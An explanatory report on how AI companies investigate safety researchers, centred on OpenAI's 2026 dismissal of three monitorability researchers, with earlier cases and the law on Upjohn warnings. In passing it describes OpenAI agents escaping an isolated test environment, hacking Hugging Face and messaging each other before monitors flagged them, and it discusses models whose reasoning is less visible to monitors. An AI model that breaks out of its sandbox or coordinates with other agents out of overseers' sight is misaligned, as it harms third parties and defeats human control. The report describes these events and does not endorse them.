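# Rights of safety researchers during internal investigations at AI companies

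## What is an internal investigation, and what is a safety researcher's place in it?

An internal investigation is an inquiry that a company runs, or pays others to run, into the conduct of its people or an incident at the company. Employers of all kinds investigate matters such as missing money, harassment complaints, bribes and stolen data. In the United States, no single statute governs the process. *Guide to Workplace Investigations*, by Skaistis, Hilfers and Zhang, describes a mix of federal, state and local rules, which employers supplement with their own handbooks and codes of conduct.

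AI companies also investigate their staff, including safety researchers, whose job is to find out how an AI system could do harm and to make that harm less likely. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had fired three safety researchers after an investigation into their handling of sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a case like that, the employer makes the accusation, gathers the evidence and decides the penalty. The researcher's protection comes from a limited set of laws and whatever the company has promised.

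### Four kinds of inquiry

In a leak investigation, a company tries to find out who passed its information to outsiders. Investigators usually start with the leaked information, such as a memo quoted in a newspaper, and look at everyone who could have opened it, so the investigation can involve dozens of people who had no part in the leak. Security staff run it, generally with in-house lawyers. The same people handle other security breaches, such as an employee getting around access controls.

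A personnel misconduct investigation more often starts with a named complainant and a named colleague, and human resources or the compliance department usually handles it. Companies don't always separate these cases from leak cases. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists media leaks and "exfiltration of internal information" as misconduct alongside bullying and bribery. The company says Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal and Security typically lead investigations, often working with human resources.

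The purpose of a technical incident investigation is to find out what a system did and why the safeguards failed. Engineers and security responders do most of the work. The best-documented example at an AI company followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reconstructed the events itself and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also worked with the research organizations METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment of the models' behavior.

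Finally, a board of directors can commission a review, typically when the executives who would normally oversee an inquiry are implicated. Skaistis and colleagues recommend using an outside law firm when a complaint concerns senior managers or board members. The firm then reports to the board or one of its committees, which makes it more independent of management than a security team would be, though its client is still the company.

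### From trigger to discipline

*Internal Investigations of Organizations* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2025) gives the fullest public description of the usual steps in an internal investigation. It is an unaltered reprint of 2023 guidance from the International Organization for Standardization. The guidance is voluntary, but OpenAI's much shorter published list of steps follows roughly the same order.

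*Conducting Internal Investigations*, by Chunias, Braceras and MacLeman, lists subpoenas, lawsuits, whistleblower complaints and internal audit findings among the common triggers of an investigation. At an AI company, an alert from a monitoring tool can also trigger one. Investigators then make a preliminary assessment of whether the allegation is serious, credible and specific enough to pursue.

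A warning about a dangerous model may not trigger an investigation. When an OpenAI employee escalates what the company calls an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It does treat intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which goes to the investigators. But if a researcher reports a dangerous model and the company then suspects them of leaking the evidence, the only formal investigation could be the one into the leak.

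Whoever sets the scope of an inquiry decides which allegations, people and period it will cover, and so limits what it can find. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they focused "mostly" on that week, and that earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's own investigation process were out of scope. But OpenAI reports that its agents first exchanged messages in May and that an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. The outside investigators could therefore describe how the agents behaved in July, but the question of whether staff should have raised the alarm in the spring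 was left to OpenAI.

Early on, the company sends employees a preservation notice, also called a legal hold, telling them to keep documents and messages that may serve as evidence. Lawyers want this done quickly because, after a workplace complaint, "the potential for litigation should be presumed," according to the Utah State Bar's *Conducting Internal Investigations*. At OpenAI, failing to keep records under a legal hold is itself misconduct. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance even suggests that organizations might ban employees under investigation from resigning. That would be hard to reconcile with American employment law, which generally leaves people free to quit.

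**Data collection.** Investigators copy email, chat messages and the contents of work computers. Under the same guidance, they may image an employee's computer over the company network without the employee's knowledge, recover deleted files, and list what the employee copied to external drives. They should also consider whether to suspend the employee and cut off access to offices and systems. Losing that access can be serious for a researcher, whose experiment logs, notes and messages first raising a concern are probably all on those systems.

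The investigator decides whom to interview. Skaistis and colleagues note that many company codes require current employees to cooperate fully or face discipline, up to dismissal. Interviews usually have either one interviewer and a note-taker or two interviewers.

**Findings.** The investigator concludes that the allegation is substantiated, unsubstantiated or inconclusive. Skaistis and colleagues advise employers to give the complainant and the accused only the findings, not the full report. OpenAI commits to giving anyone who reports misconduct an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

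At OpenAI, the investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, the accused should hear the specific allegations and have a chance to answer them before any punishment. The factors it lists for managers to weigh when choosing a penalty include the seriousness of the conduct, publicity, the government's likely reaction and the need for deterrence. A researcher whose case has reached the newspapers may therefore face a different penalty from a colleague who did the same thing without press coverage.

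### Reporter, witness, subject, author

An employee can be involved in an investigation as the reporter, who raised the concern, as a witness, who answers questions about events or other people, or as a subject, whose own conduct is under investigation. Safety researchers have often also produced the technical evidence, by running the test, writing the memo or building the monitor.

None of these roles is fixed. The Hugging Face incident illustrates how easily they could shift, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI treated anyone this way. The internal team that noticed the agents' messages in May had firsthand evidence of what the models were doing. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals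 could have prompted an earlier response. If an investigator asked who knew about the messages and whom they told, the people on that team would become witnesses. A team member who had told nobody, or had told someone outside the company, would then become a subject of the investigation, perhaps partway through a single interview.

The published guidance does little to mark the point at which a witness becomes a subject of the investigation. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, investigators who find a further violation should widen the scope and document the change. They should inform the subject of the specific allegations before discipline, but no step requires them to stop and tell a witness that the inquiry has turned to the witness's own conduct, so an employee who came in to help may keep answering freely.

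The subject of an investigation may also become a complainant partway through, by alleging that the real reason for the inquiry is a safety report made months earlier. Skaistis and colleagues advise the investigator to assess the new complaint like any other, and to ask in-house counsel what steps would keep later discipline from looking retaliatory. This is sensible advice for an employer, but it is less satisfactory for the researcher, because the lawyers who assess the complaint work for the company it is about.

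### The legal vocabulary

*At-will employment* is the usual American rule that either side may end a job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. It applies in California, where most of the large American AI companies have their headquarters, and most OpenAI staff work on these terms, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. A company therefore doesn't have to prove misconduct to dismiss someone. A dismissal after a careless investigation, or none, is still lawful unless a statute, a contract or public policy forbids it. Company policies promising fair treatment may not change this. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, cautions that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say they do and the employment contract does not disclaim them. In Britain and most EU countries, by contrast, an employer generally needs a fair reason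 to dismiss someone, though in Britain the employee must first have served a qualifying period.

*Attorney-client privilege* is the right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence if they were made to get legal advice. In a company investigation, this right belongs to the company, so its lawyers normally begin an interview by saying that they represent only the company (the "Upjohn warning"). Skaistis and colleagues write that legal advice must be a primary purpose of the investigation for the privilege to apply, and that it likely does not cover inquiries in the ordinary course of business. The privilege therefore probably would not cover an engineering team's routine post-mortem.

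*Work product* is material that lawyers, or people working for them, prepare in anticipation of litigation. Interview summaries and investigation plans are typical examples. Opponents in a lawsuit can obtain work product only in limited circumstances.

A *protected disclosure* is a report for which the law shields the reporter from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, its recipient and whether the reporter's belief is reasonable. Because the recipient matters, the same facts may be protected in a letter to a state attorney general but not in a message to a journalist.

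*Retaliation* is harm done to an employee because of a protected disclosure. Besides dismissal, Skaistis and colleagues include other actions by an employer that could discourage people from raising complaints. A company's definition can be broader or narrower than the legal one. OpenAI's is partly broader, because it covers "intentionally isolating" someone who raised a concern, whether or not a statute protects that concern, and partly narrower, because it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Disputes are likely to focus on that exclusion, since a poor review after a safety report could be either retaliation or honest feedback.

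### Why police rules do not apply

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, and the Fifth allows a person to refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, but both restrain the government, not private companies. A private company can therefore search its own computers without a warrant and fire an employee for staying silent. According to Skaistis and colleagues, employees may have no legal right to refuse an interview, even if their answers tend to incriminate them, unless a contract provides otherwise. Government employees have more protection because the amendments apply to their employer.

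The law still places some limits on company investigations. Federal law restricts lie-detector tests by private employers, state laws protect certain personal online accounts, and California's constitutional right to privacy, unusually, binds private parties as well as officials. The Fifth Amendment still applies if the police question the researcher. It may be of little use by then, because police and regulators can often compel a company to hand over some of what its investigation gathered, which might include the researcher's earlier answers.

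### What sets safety researchers apart

Nearly everything so far applies equally to an accountant or a salesperson. Safety researchers differ in that looking for danger is their normal work, whereas an accountant who finds fraud has usually come across something outside their routine duties. A safety researcher may do the job well by showing that a model deceives its users or can break out of its test environment. Their ordinary files therefore contain a lot of material that would embarrass the company in public and might interest a regulator. Much of it involves no misconduct by anyone, so it is hard to handle in a process meant to decide whether a person broke a rule.

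Safety researchers' work also involves outside evaluators. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with specific nonpublic information, for a study of catastrophic risk. In the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI kept the right to remove nonpublic information from what they published. During such work, someone at the company has to answer the evaluators' questions and decide how much to explain in each message.

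Those explanations can easily involve trade secrets, such as how the company trains a model, what an unreleased one can do, or where the security is weak. OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. An outside evaluator is a third party, so whether a disclosure to one is misconduct depends on what the company authorized and how clearly it said so. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, said the company told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. He said publicly that talking to METR was his job, ABC News reported.

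## What have investigations of AI safety staff looked like so far?

Most of what the public knows about these investigations comes from cases in which someone lost their job. If a company cleared a researcher or quietly warned one, outsiders would probably never hear of it, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often companies investigate safety staff or find nothing. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, and the best documented ended with the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026.

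### The researchers and the article about Astra

All three worked on keeping advanced AI models under human oversight. Much of that work concerned chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers. A person or another program can read those steps and may catch a plan to cheat or deceive. Researchers call a model "monitorable" to the extent that this check works. A model becomes less monitorable if it does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

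*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after their dismissal, gives the fullest account of their side. They had started a cross-industry position paper on monitorability before they joined OpenAI. Korbak later studied why monitorability had dropped in the company's "Astra-class" models, and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, also worked on monitorability and on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI co-led the program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

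On September 1, 2026, the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the model reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to people. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak of design details and tried to trace the source. The three safety researchers were obvious people to question because they knew the subject well and had reason to worry about it.

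They deny being the source and say they do not know who was. They also argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for hard-to-monitor designs. The article plausibly did hurt those efforts, since rivals are less likely to discuss unreleased designs with a company whose plans end up in the news. But someone who had lost faith in the talks might not have been deterred by this, so the argument is only limited evidence that they weren't the source.

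OpenAI has reportedly used its own models to look for leakers. The Information reported in early 2026 that security staff gave the text of a news article to a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and messages. The model then identified files or channels the information might have come from, and who could open them. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did this after the Astra article.

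A tool like this can shorten the list of suspects but can do little more without other evidence. If 50 people could open a document and exactly one of them leaked it, access alone makes each of them only 2% likely to be the leaker. A search for people who had written about the same topic would also tend to pick out the safety researchers who studied it, whether or not any of them had spoken to a journalist.

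### Phones and disappearing messages

Later in September, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Free Press Journal. Whether the researchers could lawfully have refused depends partly on state law.

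OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher then at Redwood Research. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly found that their Signal chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, a setting that automatically deletes messages after a period the users choose. Emarat Al Youm's *إقالة باحثين في "أوبن إيه آي" بعد اكتشاف محادثات سرية* (2026), which also draws on the Journal, attributes the setting to only some of the three.

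Greenblatt wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face incident with Wijk and Cotra, so some OpenAI employees had legitimate reasons to discuss nonpublic matters with him. But permission to discuss the July incident would not automatically cover the design of Astra, and an informal chat could easily move from one to the other, especially as both concerned how well people could monitor the company's models.

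The disappearing messages can show that a conversation took place and that the participants did not keep it, but not what they said. People set messages to disappear for ordinary reasons, such as limiting what a thief could read on a stolen phone. But OpenAI could reasonably object to employees discussing its work in a channel that left no record. Using such a channel would be more serious if the researchers had already received a notice to preserve records. If the messages were harmless, deleting them could also hurt the researchers, who can no longer produce them as proof.

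The three deny passing on confidential information, and Greenblatt has reportedly disputed the company's suspicion as well.

### The dismissals

Sources disagree on the date of the dismissals. Free Press Journal gives October 1, but may have confused the dismissals with The Wall Street Journal's first report of them, which appeared that day. In their letter, published on Thursday, October 8, the researchers wrote that OpenAI had fired them "last week", and OpenAI used the same words on October 9. Emarat Al Youm, writing on October 23, placed the dismissals in the previous month. If every source except Free Press Journal is right, OpenAI dismissed the three between Monday, September 28 and Wednesday, September 30.

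Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him at a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He says OpenAI gave him the reason verbally and not in writing, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

When the Journal's story appeared, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Early coverage alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI did not say what the information was or which organization had received it.

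The first version of the Journal's story did not name the researchers. The Journal added their names later, citing anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter. Korbak and colleagues say they did not give the news to the media and would have preferred to avoid publicity. By the time they published their own account a week later, readers already knew them as people OpenAI had accused of a breach of trust.

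### Three different explanations

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they describe as responsible for overseeing safety at the company. They also posted separately about why they were dismissed, and the three explanations concern quite different conduct.

Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. The letter does not describe the messages. It calls the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time", and says Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood. He also had to communicate closely with METR's staff to build trust with them.

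**Wang** says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing which were which. She accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

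OpenAI could check most of Wang's account. Her requests to IT, her message to the executive and the opening of the email should all have left records. But these records are probably on OpenAI's systems, where Wang can no longer look for them. Even if her account is entirely accurate, OpenAI could still argue that she should have done more to get the access removed, though that would be a much less serious accusation than deliberately reading an executive's mail.

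**Balesni** says OpenAI dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", according to Free Press Journal. It is unclear whether those were the company's words or his summary. He has also said he believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

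The letter therefore confirms that Balesni gave some materials to people outside the company. Constantin reports that the researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders. Both statements can be true if the materials were no longer confidential after he removed the sensitive details. This may be what he and OpenAI disagree about, and it is hard to assess without the materials.

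Korbak and colleagues also mention rumors about a "shared board-level memo". They say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer what they believe is a mistaken assumption. If the memo was part of the case against them, OpenAI departed from the usual guidance that an accused employee should hear each specific allegation before being punished. But the rumor may have had nothing to do with OpenAI's decision.

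### OpenAI's reply

On October 9, OpenAI said in a public statement that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company described the matter as a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

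A company can have good reasons to say so little. Details might reveal the information it wanted to protect, further embarrass former employees, or create problems in a lawsuit. But a collective statement about "violations" makes it hard to judge each of the three researchers individually. Opening an executive's email is very different from talking to an outside evaluator, and one researcher may have broken a rule while another did not.

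It is undisputed that OpenAI investigated and dismissed all three, and that it said publicly they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The letter is firsthand evidence of what the researchers claim, but not of whether their claims are true. The accounts of the requests to unlock phones, the Signal chats and the role of the Astra article rest on the Journal's reporting. The remaining disputes are mostly about the following points.

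| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Were the rules clear? | They violated "clear policies". | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed. |
| What did they do wrong? | They mishandled sensitive information, in a pattern of misconduct. | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time. Wang opened one email by accident. |
| Did contact with METR play a part? | OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. | Korbak says the company told him that it was the reason. |
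| Were the dismissals about safety? | No. | Balesni says the company fired them for putting safety first. |

The first row is probably the easiest to resolve. OpenAI could publish the relevant policies, with sensitive parts removed, and the dates employees received them. If a written rule in August allowed employees to discuss incident details with evaluators only through an approved channel, and Korbak used Signal, the company's case would look fairly strong. If the rule came later, or the company had encouraged informal contact, its case would look much weaker.

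On September 12, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had also publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, according to Korbak and colleagues. This would have made it harder for someone in Korbak's position to know what they could tell evaluators, though it didn't mean employees could tell them whatever they liked, since employees themselves can't see everything. The letter asks OpenAI to keep this commitment and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

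The inquiry reportedly began as a search for The Information's source, but OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of that leak. Its statements refer more broadly to the handling of sensitive information. Investigators may well have found real violations while looking for something else. Still, if a company searches the phones and email of enough people, it will probably find that several of them have broken some rule. To judge these three fairly, one would therefore need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who had done similar things.

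### An arrest two weeks later

On October 13, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reported another OpenAI case, in which the FBI had arrested an engineer at the company. OpenAI had found a concealed recording device in a room used for highly confidential meetings. It also dismissed the engineer, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026).

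The researchers were dismissed before this arrest, although Free Press Journal describes the dismissals as following it. OpenAI said the engineer had planted the device only a few days before it was found, so the discovery can't explain why security staff were asking for phones in September. It may explain why the company was unwilling to soften its position afterward.

The engineer's case, though unrelated to safety research, is a useful comparison because it went to the police. The allegation against him is much more serious than anything OpenAI has publicly alleged about the three researchers. Yet as a defendant in a federal criminal case, he is entitled to a written charge and a lawyer, and can contest the evidence before a judge. The researchers had no equivalent rights in their employer's investigation.

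### The letter from Congress

On October 22 the Journal published the report describing the phones and Signal chats. The summary of the Hindustan Times version, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

A week later, on October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. Constantin reports that the lawmakers want to know what the three researchers shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also ask whether the company has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they want Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety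 information.

Answers to the first set of questions would resolve much of the dispute. But the letter came from individual members of Congress, who cannot compel a company to answer unless a committee or the House itself issues a subpoena. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

The lawmakers call the three "apparent whistleblowers", which partly prejudges whether they were. The researchers describe most of the contacts at issue as part of their normal work and deny leaking anything. Explaining an incident to an evaluator at the company's request is quite different from secretly reporting the company to a regulator, and the law on protected disclosures may treat the two differently.

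The letter also says that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the lawmakers, who cite The New York Times. The lawmakers say OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Congressman Greg Casar did not mention these warnings, which would mean Congress learned of them from the press. Casar had already complained about the replies from both OpenAI and Anthropic, calling their "unwillingness" to provide the requested information "deeply concerning" in a statement from his office.

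### Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024

The closest precedent is also from OpenAI, which reportedly fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Silicon UK, citing The Information, reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

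Much less is public about Izmailov's case. Aschenbrenner's own account begins before the supposed leak. He wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and research secrets from foreign espionage, particularly by China. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi quotes this account and finds the company's reported response absurd.

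The later investigation concerned a different document, about preparedness, safety and security measures, which Aschenbrenner had shared with three outside researchers. He says this was normal practice at OpenAI at the time and that he had first removed anything sensitive. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, the company reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline when it said it wanted to solve alignment in four years.

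This reply is partly persuasive, but the two statements differ slightly. A public goal of solving a research problem within four years suggests that the company thinks powerful AI might arrive by then. A competitor could still learn something extra from an internal document that uses that timeline as the basis for planning. That may not justify dismissing someone, particularly if colleagues routinely shared similar documents.

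Before OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a company lawyer also asked him about his views on safety and security, the superalignment team's "loyalty" to OpenAI, and his activities during the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. These questions are hard to connect to a search for a leaked document and would make more sense if the company was trying to decide whether it could trust him in general. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had said it fired him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the security memo he had shared with its board.

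In both this case and the 2026 case, OpenAI objected to contact with outside researchers, and the employee said he had removed sensitive details and followed the norms of the time. OpenAI had two years between the cases to write a precise rule on what researchers may share with outsiders and who must approve it. If it did, that would support its claim that the policies were clear by 2026.

### Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021

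Google's investigation of Margaret Mitchell began with a computer alert. Mitchell co-led the company's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, who left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. In January 2021 Mitchell reportedly used automated scripts to search her work email for evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru.

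Google locked Mitchell out of her corporate account. The company said its security systems had detected an account copying thousands of files and sharing them with several external accounts. She stayed locked out for about a month while Google reviewed her conduct. In February it fired her, citing multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

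Both descriptions of her conduct could be accurate. An employee who fears losing access to evidence has a reason to copy it quickly, and on a security system this looks much the same as theft. The lockout also stopped Mitchell from using her work files to defend herself. Google had a legitimate interest in stopping the transfer of other people's private data, but it could have done that and still let her or a neutral person search the preserved files for relevant material.

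### Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early 2026 in a case that did not involve a leak. She had opposed the company's plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. KFGO, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report without naming her, said the company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI has said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

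An outsider can't tell who is right. A company has to investigate a credible complaint of discrimination, even against an employee who has recently criticized a product, because exempting critics would leave their colleagues unprotected. But the company had a reason to want a critic gone, so it would help to know whether the complaint came before or after she objected to the product, and whether the people who decided the case had also disagreed with her about it.

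### Cases at other companies

Public cases outside OpenAI and Google are scarce. In autumn 2026, CBS News carried a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who had given testimony warning about AI. Such testimony might lead a company to investigate an employee, but it is not evidence that Anthropic did. OpenAI gets a lot of press attention and its former employees have been unusually willing to talk, so the larger number of public cases there does not show that it investigates its staff more often than its competitors do.

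### How the cases compare

| Case | Reported trigger | Who ran the inquiry | Reasons in writing? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni (OpenAI, 2026) | News article about Astra | OpenAI's security team | No, according to Korbak; unclear for the others | None known |
| Aschenbrenner (OpenAI, 2024) | Suspected leak; document shared with outside researchers | A lawyer asked questions; other roles unclear | Unclear | None known |
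| Mitchell (Google, 2021) | Automated alert about copied files | Google | Unclear; Google gave reasons publicly | None known |
| Beiermeister (OpenAI, 2026) | Allegation of sex discrimination | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

All of these investigations except Beiermeister's began because the company thought information had been shared improperly. In most of them, the employee had also recently raised a concern or argued with management. This is weak evidence that the concern caused the investigation, because safety staff raise concerns as part of their job. Almost any safety researcher whom a company dismisses, for good reasons or bad, will have recently criticized something. Stronger evidence would be a company punishing a critic more harshly than other employees who did the same thing, or telling an employee that a safety report counted against them. Aschenbrenner says his employer told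 him this.

If a company puts its reasons for a dismissal in writing, others can later check whether its explanation has changed. OpenAI's public explanation is more general than the one Korbak says it gave him. Without a dismissal letter, a court or a member of Congress would have to rely on people's memories of a short and probably tense meeting.

None of the inquiries is known to have had an independent decision-maker. After the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI let outsiders check its conclusions. An outside review of the three dismissals would have been a much smaller job, perhaps requiring only a few days with the messages, the policies and the people involved.

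The October 8 letter was the closest known thing to an appeal in these cases. OpenAI had already dismissed the writers when they sent it to bodies responsible for safety at the company, and they did not ask for their jobs back.

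## Whose lawyer asks the questions, and who owns the answers?

The lawyer who asked Leopold Aschenbrenner about the superalignment team's "loyalty" represented OpenAI. If the conversation was held so that the lawyer could give OpenAI legal advice, OpenAI held the attorney-client privilege over Aschenbrenner's answers. An employee in that position generally can't stop the company from giving the answers to a prosecutor, and has little chance of obtaining the lawyer's notes.

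### The Upjohn case

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) arose from an internal investigation at Upjohn, an American drug maker. In January 1976, auditors found that one of the company's foreign subsidiaries had paid foreign officials to win government business. Gerard Thomas, Upjohn's general counsel, investigated with outside lawyers. They sent a questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, then interviewed those managers and about 33 other officers and employees.

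Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the tax authorities. The tax authorities then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, and Upjohn refused. Rothstein writes in *The Story of Upjohn Co. v. United States* that Thomas had taken great care to build a strong claim to attorney-client privilege, but lost in two lower courts.

The second of those courts applied the "control group" test, under which the privilege covered only people senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice. Anyone more junior was not the client, so the company's opponents could obtain their communications with its lawyers. The court feared that a wider privilege would encourage senior managers to ignore unpleasant facts and create a "zone of silence" around companies.

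The Supreme Court rejected the control group test. A lawyer needs the facts before giving advice, and the people who know them are often far from the top of the company. Junior employees can also get a company into serious legal trouble. Under the test, a lawyer had to either interview these employees and risk creating evidence for the other side, or risk never learning what had happened. The test was also unpredictable. One court had counted managers in a research department as part of the control group, while another had left out two directors of research. Most safety researchers at an AI company would probably fall outside the control group.

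The Court relied on the circumstances at Upjohn and declined to replace the test with a general rule. Employees had spoken to the company's lawyers on their superiors' orders, about matters within their duties. They knew the purpose was legal advice for the company, and the company had kept their answers confidential. Chief Justice Burger wanted a clearer rule that would also cover former employees. The majority left open whether the privilege covers them, but many federal courts have since extended it to them, which could matter to a researcher whom the company's lawyers question after dismissal.

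*Upjohn* is a federal decision, and a state court hearing a state-law claim may apply different rules. In *Snider v. Superior Court* (2003), a California appeals court relied on state law in declining to follow the U.S. Supreme Court. California has long treated an employee who merely saw what happened as an independent witness, whose statement to the company's lawyer is not privileged. It is less clear how this applies to a safety researcher whose job was to run the test in question.

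### How the warning developed

The Supreme Court did not require lawyers to warn anyone. But once interviews with ordinary employees could be privileged, companies and employees began to argue over who held the privilege. These disputes became more important when federal prosecutors started to reward companies for handing over evidence. A company that wanted credit for cooperating had to be free to hand over its interview notes, and an employee who believed the company's lawyer also represented them might try to prevent it from doing so.

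The ABA WCCC Working Group's *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), written by a task force of the American Bar Association's white-collar crime committee, describes the warning as a way to make clear that the company alone owns the attorney-client privilege. The warning also helps employees judge their own risks. Lawyers sometimes call it a "corporate Miranda warning", a misleading comparison to the warning American police give suspects in custody before questioning them. Police inform suspects of their rights to silence and a lawyer, whereas a company's lawyer is mostly telling employees about rights they don't have.

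*Navigating Conflicting Roles* points out that no statute sets the wording of the warning, so companies can phrase it differently. The ABA WCCC Working Group recommends that lawyers read from a prepared text and record that they did so. It found that most lawyers gave the warning orally and seldom asked employees to sign anything, because they worried that formality would make employees less candid. Some softened the wording for the same reason.

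### What each part costs the employee

The lawyer first explains that they represent only the company, not the employee personally. Nobody conducting the interview therefore owes the employee advice or loyalty. A researcher can easily forget this if the interviewer is an in-house lawyer who has helped them with publications or contracts for years. If the employee asks whether they need their own lawyer, the working group recommends that the interviewer say they can't advise on that, but that the employee has a right to separate counsel.

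The lawyer then states the purpose of the interview, which is to gather facts so that the lawyer can advise the company. This statement mainly helps the company, as evidence that the conversation met the conditions in *Upjohn*. It does not settle whether the employee is a witness or a subject of the investigation. The working group suggests that lawyers who see a conflict of interest should consider saying so, and should explain that conflicts can emerge later. An employee who hears only the standard wording may have to ask about their status and any conflicts.

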